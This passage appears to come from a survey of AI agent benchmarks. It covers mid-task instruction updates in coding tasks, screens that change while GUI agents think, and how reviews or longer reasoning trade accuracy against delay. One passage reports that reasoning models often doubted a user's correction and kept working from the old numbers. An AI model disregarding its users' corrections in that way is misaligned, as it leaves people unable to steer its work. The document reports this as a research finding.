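Their additional experiments, on five systems, also lack this arm. One experiment added three kinds of help in turn: a notice that something had changed, a read-only view of the current state, and the removal of all dialogue from before the update. Together these raised paired success by 6.0 to 8.7 points. Removing the old dialogue gave the largest gain in four of the five systems, which suggests that an outdated history is part of the problem. But paired success reached only 10.9% to 17.5%, and without $V_{\text{new}}$ nobody can tell how much of the remaining failure comes from harder tasks.

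The other experiment varied the number of tokens available after the save point. Each doubling of the budget, up to four times the normal amount, added 0.8 to 2.7 points, and the next two doublings together added at most 0.3. A shortage of tokens therefore explains little of the failure in these five systems. The experiment left out GPT-6 Astra because its ordinary paired success is already higher than any of the five systems' final scores.

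Some updates can't be made before the agent starts work. For example, a change that invalidates earlier tool calls has no such effect if the agent hasn't made any. An experimenter could instead compare such an update with a harmless change made at the same moment, and report results on the original tests separately from those on the new checks.

### Experiments with fixed requirements

In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 200 repair tasks. Up to three times per run, when an agent reached the relevant code, a simulated user edited it in a way that conflicted with the task and sent a message about the edit. The agents were still scored on the original tests. The average success rate fell by 7.7 points, with losses ranging from 1.3 to 16.5 points.

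Across seven models, the conflicting edits lowered the average by 7.2 points, while small edits that agreed with the task but didn't solve it changed it by only 0.1 points. The drop therefore came from the conflict rather than from the user's editing itself.

Fixed tests are a problem when the user wants to keep the conflicting code. One sample message asks the agent to keep the edit as written, but an agent that complies fails the tests. In 63.3% of the failures that Tan and colleagues examined, the conflicting code remained at the end. Some of these failures may have occurred because the agent deferred to the user, not because it was unable to repair the code.

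Tan and colleagues also report retention, from 60.8% to 96.0%, but these figures aren't comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 30.20%. Tan and colleagues count a task as solved if at least two of three runs succeed, which reduces the effect of chance. If each run on a task has a 90% chance of success, a single rerun retains 90% of successes, while a majority of three runs retains 97%.

A heavier interruption can lower an agent's success rate even when the task and its code stay the same. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 coding tasks in stages, either consecutively or interleaved with stages of four other unfinished tasks. Each task had its own copy of the code, and the main task had the same requirements and tests in both conditions. Switching lowered the success rate by an average of 11.5 points across seven agents. The tasks were chosen partly based on the results of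 earlier runs, so the gap might differ on a random set of tasks.

Two experiments include a condition that SWE-Shift lacks, in which the agent gets the final requirements from the start. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) compared complete instructions with instructions that a simulated user revealed during the work. On 75 tasks with the same final tests, revealing the instructions gradually lowered the success rate from 48.0% to 24.7% for GPT-5.5 and from 50.7% to 26.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the drop came from missing information rather than disruption, because the simulated user sometimes never mentioned a necessary requirement. When a model assigned reasons for the failed runs, about 12% of those reasons were such omissions.

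In the second experiment, agents saw every revision before they started work. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stated the final requirements of five coding tasks either directly or through a series of messages that repeated, split, replaced or cancelled instructions. Average success was 78.8% with the direct statement and 78.7% with the other four versions. Comparison with the previous experiment suggests that revising instructions does more harm once work has begun, although the two experiments used different tasks and agents.

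The same data show that retention can be misleading without a rerun. Of 100 sets in which the run with the direct statement succeeded, 35 included a failure with at least one of the other four versions. But if every run independently had a 78.7% chance of success, 62% of the sets would include a failure in four further runs. The version that only repeated the instructions had the most failures, 19, compared with 8 to 13 for the others.

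### Early and late updates

GPT-6 Astra's paired success was 20.05 points lower when the update came late than when it came early. GLM-5.3-Flash's was 2.97 points higher, but that could be chance, since it amounts to fewer than four of the 120 scenarios. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), reliably detecting a 2-point gain on a 500-task coding benchmark takes about nine full runs.

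GPT-6 Astra's fall is much larger, but the positions don't mark the same stage of work for every agent. Huang and colleagues took a reference solution and counted its actions up to the first one that depended on the update. If there are $N$ such actions, position $j$ comes after

$$k_j = \left\lceil \frac{jN}{10} \right\rceil$$

actions by the agent, where the brackets mean rounding up. If $N$ is 20, the nine positions come after actions 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 18.

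The "90%" position is 90% of the way through the reference solution's preparation, not through the agent's task. After 18 actions, one agent may still be reading files, while another has already written a complete repair that the update makes wrong, so it has more to undo. A late update could therefore hurt a fast agent and leave a slow one unaffected, even if both are equally good at handling changes. The positions in the experiment with missing information were based on each model's average run length, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

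The token budget may also matter. Each continuation gets a million tokens wherever the update occurs, but the budget counts all the text the model reads at every call. With a history of 10,000 tokens, the agent can make at most 100 calls, and with 50,000 it can make at most 20. Late continuations have longer histories, so they may run out of tokens after fewer actions, though they may also need fewer.

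Credit for finishing early has the opposite effect and raises paired success. If an agent completes the original task before the update is due, the update never happens, and the pair counts as a success once the evaluator has verified the work. This can happen more often at late positions. Suppose that at an early position, 60 of 100 unchanged continuations succeed, and 15 of those also succeed with the update. Paired success is 15%. At a late position, suppose 20 of the 60 successful runs finish before the update, and 10 of the remaining 40 also succeed with it. Paired success doubles to 30%, although the agent still copes with a quarter of the updates it receives (15 of 60, then 10 of 40).

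The numerator of retention excludes these early finishes. If the denominator still includes them as successes of the unchanged continuation, retention falls from 25% (10/40) to 17% (10/60) in this example. Results by position should therefore list early finishes separately, with retention calculated only over runs that received the update.

Early finishing had little effect on the actual results. Multiplying GPT-6 Astra's success rate without updates by its retention, $0.6735 \times 0.3020$, gives its full paired success of 20.34%, so early finishes added almost nothing. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the same calculation falls about 0.4 points short of its paired success. If that whole difference came from the last three positions, it would add 1.2 points to their average, less than half of the 2.97-point rise.

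Late updates can lower performance even when the final task stays the same. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) altered maths problems, then restored the original problem with a correction sent partway through the model's reasoning. Accuracy generally fell more when the correction came later. The models often doubted the correction and continued with the old numbers. The researchers also tried adding a short statement, in the model's own voice, that the user had verified the update. This removed the loss on two easier sets of problems, but not on harder competition problems. The models therefore had enough reasoning left to use a late correction once they accepted it, at least on the easier problems.

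## Screens that keep moving while the agent thinks

A screen can change while an agent is still working out where to click. A notification may close, or a page may finish loading and push a button down. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) compared agents on screens that stayed still while the agent thought and on screens that kept changing. One agent's success rate fell from 96% to 29% when the changes could make its response wrong.

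### Four events in one response

Chen and Wang record the time of four events:

- **E**: the environment changes in a way that matters for the task
- **O**: an observation, such as a new screenshot, becomes available to the agent
- **D**: the decision becomes fixed, so the action can no longer change
- **A**: the application receives the action

A single figure for response time may not show what went wrong. In two runs, 400 milliseconds passed between the agent's latest screenshot and the arrival of its click, and both clicks came after a notification had disappeared. In one run, the notification disappeared between D and A, so faster delivery might have helped. In the other, it disappeared after the latest screenshot but before D, so a more recent screenshot would have shown that it was gone.

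An agent can also miss a change that appears and disappears between screenshots, or act on an old screenshot when a newer one is available.

### Paused, Replay and Live

The study has five tasks. In SWE-Shift, updates added requirements, but here the instruction stays the same and the screen changes which action will satisfy it:

| Task | What changes while the agent responds |
|---|---|
| Disappearing Notification | The button the agent must click goes away |
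| Moving Balloon | The balloon the agent must click moves |
| Expiring Authenticator Code | A new code replaces the one the agent must type |
| Displaced Button | A banner appears and pushes the button down |
| Reversing Trading Signal | A signal to buy becomes a signal to sell |

Agents face these tasks under three conditions. In Paused, the screen stands still until the agent acts. In Live, the screen keeps changing, and the action must be right for what is on screen when the application receives the action. In Replay, the agent receives the same changing observations as in Live, but a response that was right at the start still counts as correct. "Replay" here doesn't mean restoring a saved run.

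Comparing Paused with Replay isolates the effect of seeing the changes, and comparing Replay with Live isolates that of letting those changes invalidate the response.

Each experiment used 100 random seeds. On Disappearing Notification, an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in every Paused and Replay trial but failed in every Live trial, because it took 5.3 seconds to respond and the notification closed after 4 seconds. On Moving Balloon and Reversing Trading Signal, the agent met the deadline, but its success rate still fell from 100% in Paused and Replay to 0% in Live because it clicked where the balloon had been or followed a signal that had since reversed.

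The agent that fell from 96% in Replay to 29% in Live plans with one model and locates its target with another. With 100 trials per condition, the 67-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points. Chen and Wang don't name the task or the deadline for this result. The result probably comes from Disappearing Notification, where Agent S3, an agent of this type, scored 96% in Paused.

The size of such a fall depends heavily on the deadline the experimenter chooses. With a 27-billion-parameter model, Agent S3 succeeded in 88% of Live trials when it had 16 seconds to respond and in none when it had 8.

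Paused and Replay gave the same results for the Qwen agent, as expected. An ordinary agent takes a screenshot, calls the model and can't use anything that appears during the call, so it decides from the same information in both conditions. The comparison would be more informative for an agent that keeps watching the screen while it thinks. But Chen and Wang at one point describe Replay as accepting actions that were valid for the initial observation. Under that rule, an agent that followed the balloon and clicked its new position could fail.

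### A fresher click and a second model call

To separate the effect of old information from that of slow responses, Chen and Wang kept the timing of the model call, the decision and the click's arrival the same, and changed only which screenshot supplied the click's coordinates. The balloon moved at 4, 8 or 16 pixels per second. At each speed, clicks based on the first screenshot missed in all 100 trials, while clicks based on the latest screenshot before the decision became fixed hit in all 100. A faster response therefore can't explain the improvement.

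Results this uniform suggest that the trials differed very little. The results establish the effect for this balloon, but not how often an update would help on ordinary screens. The update method was also specific to each task, and with a smaller model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, it raised success from 0% to only 69%. New coordinates can't help when a trading signal reverses, because the agent then needs a new decision.

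Chen and Wang also tried running the model again on a newer screenshot when the screen changed. These are the numbers of successes in 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B:

| What happened on the screen | Keep the first action | Run the model again | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moved at 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon moved at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon moved at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
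| Balloon jumped once and then stayed still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| A new code replaced the old one once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

An update typically took about a thousandth of a second, while a second model call added as much as 6.1 seconds. When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, the second call reduced successes from 100 to zero. It more than doubled the response time, so the newer screenshot was older when the click landed than the first would have been without the second call. When the balloon jumped once and stopped, the second call added 99 successes because its screenshot was still accurate when the click landed.

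### Advice and delay

The second model call is the closest thing in the study to a mid-run intervention. Chen and Wang did not test reviews or warnings, so applying their results to either is an inference. A reviewer takes time to check an action, and a warning can make the agent think for longer. If the environment is live, the screen changes during that extra time, so the test measures the combined effect of the advice and the delay. Pausing the environment means that only the advice can affect the result.

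The delay can be long. In 16 longer episodes on another benchmark, Agent S3 spent an average of 6.9 seconds per turn reflecting on its progress. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two agents on 39 desktop tasks. One spent 22.5% of its time judging possible actions, and the other spent 33.6% reflecting on actions it had taken.

Suppose a notification closes after eight seconds. Without a review, the agent clicks after five seconds and chooses the right button 80% of the time. A review raises that to 95%, but takes one second in half the runs and four seconds in the other half. Reviewed clicks therefore arrive after either six or nine seconds. These are the success rates, with other deadlines for comparison:

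| Notification closes after | No review | Review requested but discarded | Review used | Effect of the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 8 seconds | 80% | 40% | 47.5% | −32.5 points |
| 16 seconds | 80% | 80% | 95% | +15 points |
| Never (paused) | 80% | 80% | 95% | +15 points |

The review would produce a gain of 15 points in a paused test, but it produces a loss of 32.5 points at the eight-second deadline. It would help at that deadline only if more than 84% of reviewed clicks (80/95) arrived in time.

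In the middle column, the agent waits for the review but never sees it. Like a placebo message, this control isolates the effect of the advice, in this case from the effect of the delay. At eight seconds, the agent loses 40 points from the delay and gains 7.5 from the advice. The advice adds less than it does in the paused test (15 points) because it can help only in the half of runs where the click arrives in time. So an experimenter can't predict the live result by taking the gain in a paused test and subtracting the loss from the delay.

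*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a control like this in a shooting game. The researchers had trained a small model to imitate a scripted player. To measure the effect of the model's delay alone, they made the scripted player request a decision from the model before every move, wait for the answer and ignore it. On one computer, the wait lowered the scripted player's shooting accuracy by 6.5 to 8.7 points. On another, which almost never skipped a step of the game, the wait made no measurable difference. So the effect of a delay can depend on the computer running the test as well as on the agent.

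Shin and colleagues also simulated a conveyor belt with a deadline of 0.4 seconds. The better decision-maker lost its advantage when decisions arrived after the deadline, just as the review loses its advantage in the four-second row.

Requesting a real review and discarding it is better than adding a fixed wait. In the example, the average review takes 2.5 seconds. A fixed wait of that length would put every click at 7.5 seconds, so the delay would seem harmless, even though half of the real reviews make the agent click too late.

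### Longer thinking in other live tests

Other experiments have the agent think for longer without giving it outside advice. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, tested GPT-6 Astra on 100 small games that they could run live, slow down or pause. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to extra high increased its pass rate from 58% to 75% when the games paused, but only from 8% to 9% when they ran live. The gain was 16 points smaller live, about two standard errors if the results are independent. Even at low effort, Astra was usually too slow for the live games, so more thinking could not have lowered its pass rate much. When the games ran 64 times slower, Astra passed 57% at extra high effort and 42% at low effort.

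More thinking reduced success on timed tasks in *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark set on a simulated phone whose clock runs while the model generates text. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high lowered its success on tasks with time requirements from 5.2% to zero, although it raised success on tasks that need many actions from 31.9% to 69.2%. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time spent generating text, GPT-5 with high effort succeeded on 34.4% of the timed tasks.

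Pausing a game while the model thinks can change which model scores higher. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, which took about half a second. GPT-6.1 Sol did better in five of six types of game when the games paused. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

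Pan and colleagues then used the slower model without making the faster one wait. Between games, GPT-6.1 Sol studied Jev's failures, tested corrections in paused games and wrote instructions for later attempts. Two rounds of this raised Jev's average live score to 24.19. Advice prepared before a run can therefore avoid much of the delay of reviewing during the run, but it can't respond to what happens in that run.

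### When a paused test is the right one

A paused test is appropriate when the environment also waits in ordinary use. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes coding and most computer use as settings where little changes until the agent acts. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of deployed agents, found that the most common limit on response time was on the order of minutes. Voice systems were an exception because they have to keep pace with human conversation.

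Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested reviews in a setting where the files didn't change during the review. A separate model checked coding agents' finished work and sent back its findings for repair. Four versions of this review raised average success by 5.9 to 9.5 points on command-line tasks and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on software repairs. Delay can still matter in this setting when total time is limited. In one run, the reviewer found a real fault, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before completing the repair.

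Paused tests also suit questions about the advice itself, such as which of two reviewers gives better corrections. In a live test with a short deadline, both reviewers could score zero because their answers came too late. The randomised reviews of tool calls, which used simulated customers, can also show whether a correction helps. But a shop whose real customers may leave during a review would need a live test too.

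Live tests are harder to repeat because response times vary with hardware and server load. Schneider and colleagues avoid this by advancing the environment after a fixed number of generated tokens instead of a fixed number of seconds. To test a review this way, the experimenter would also have to count the reviewer's tokens, and the token count would still leave out network delays and time spent waiting for a human reviewer.
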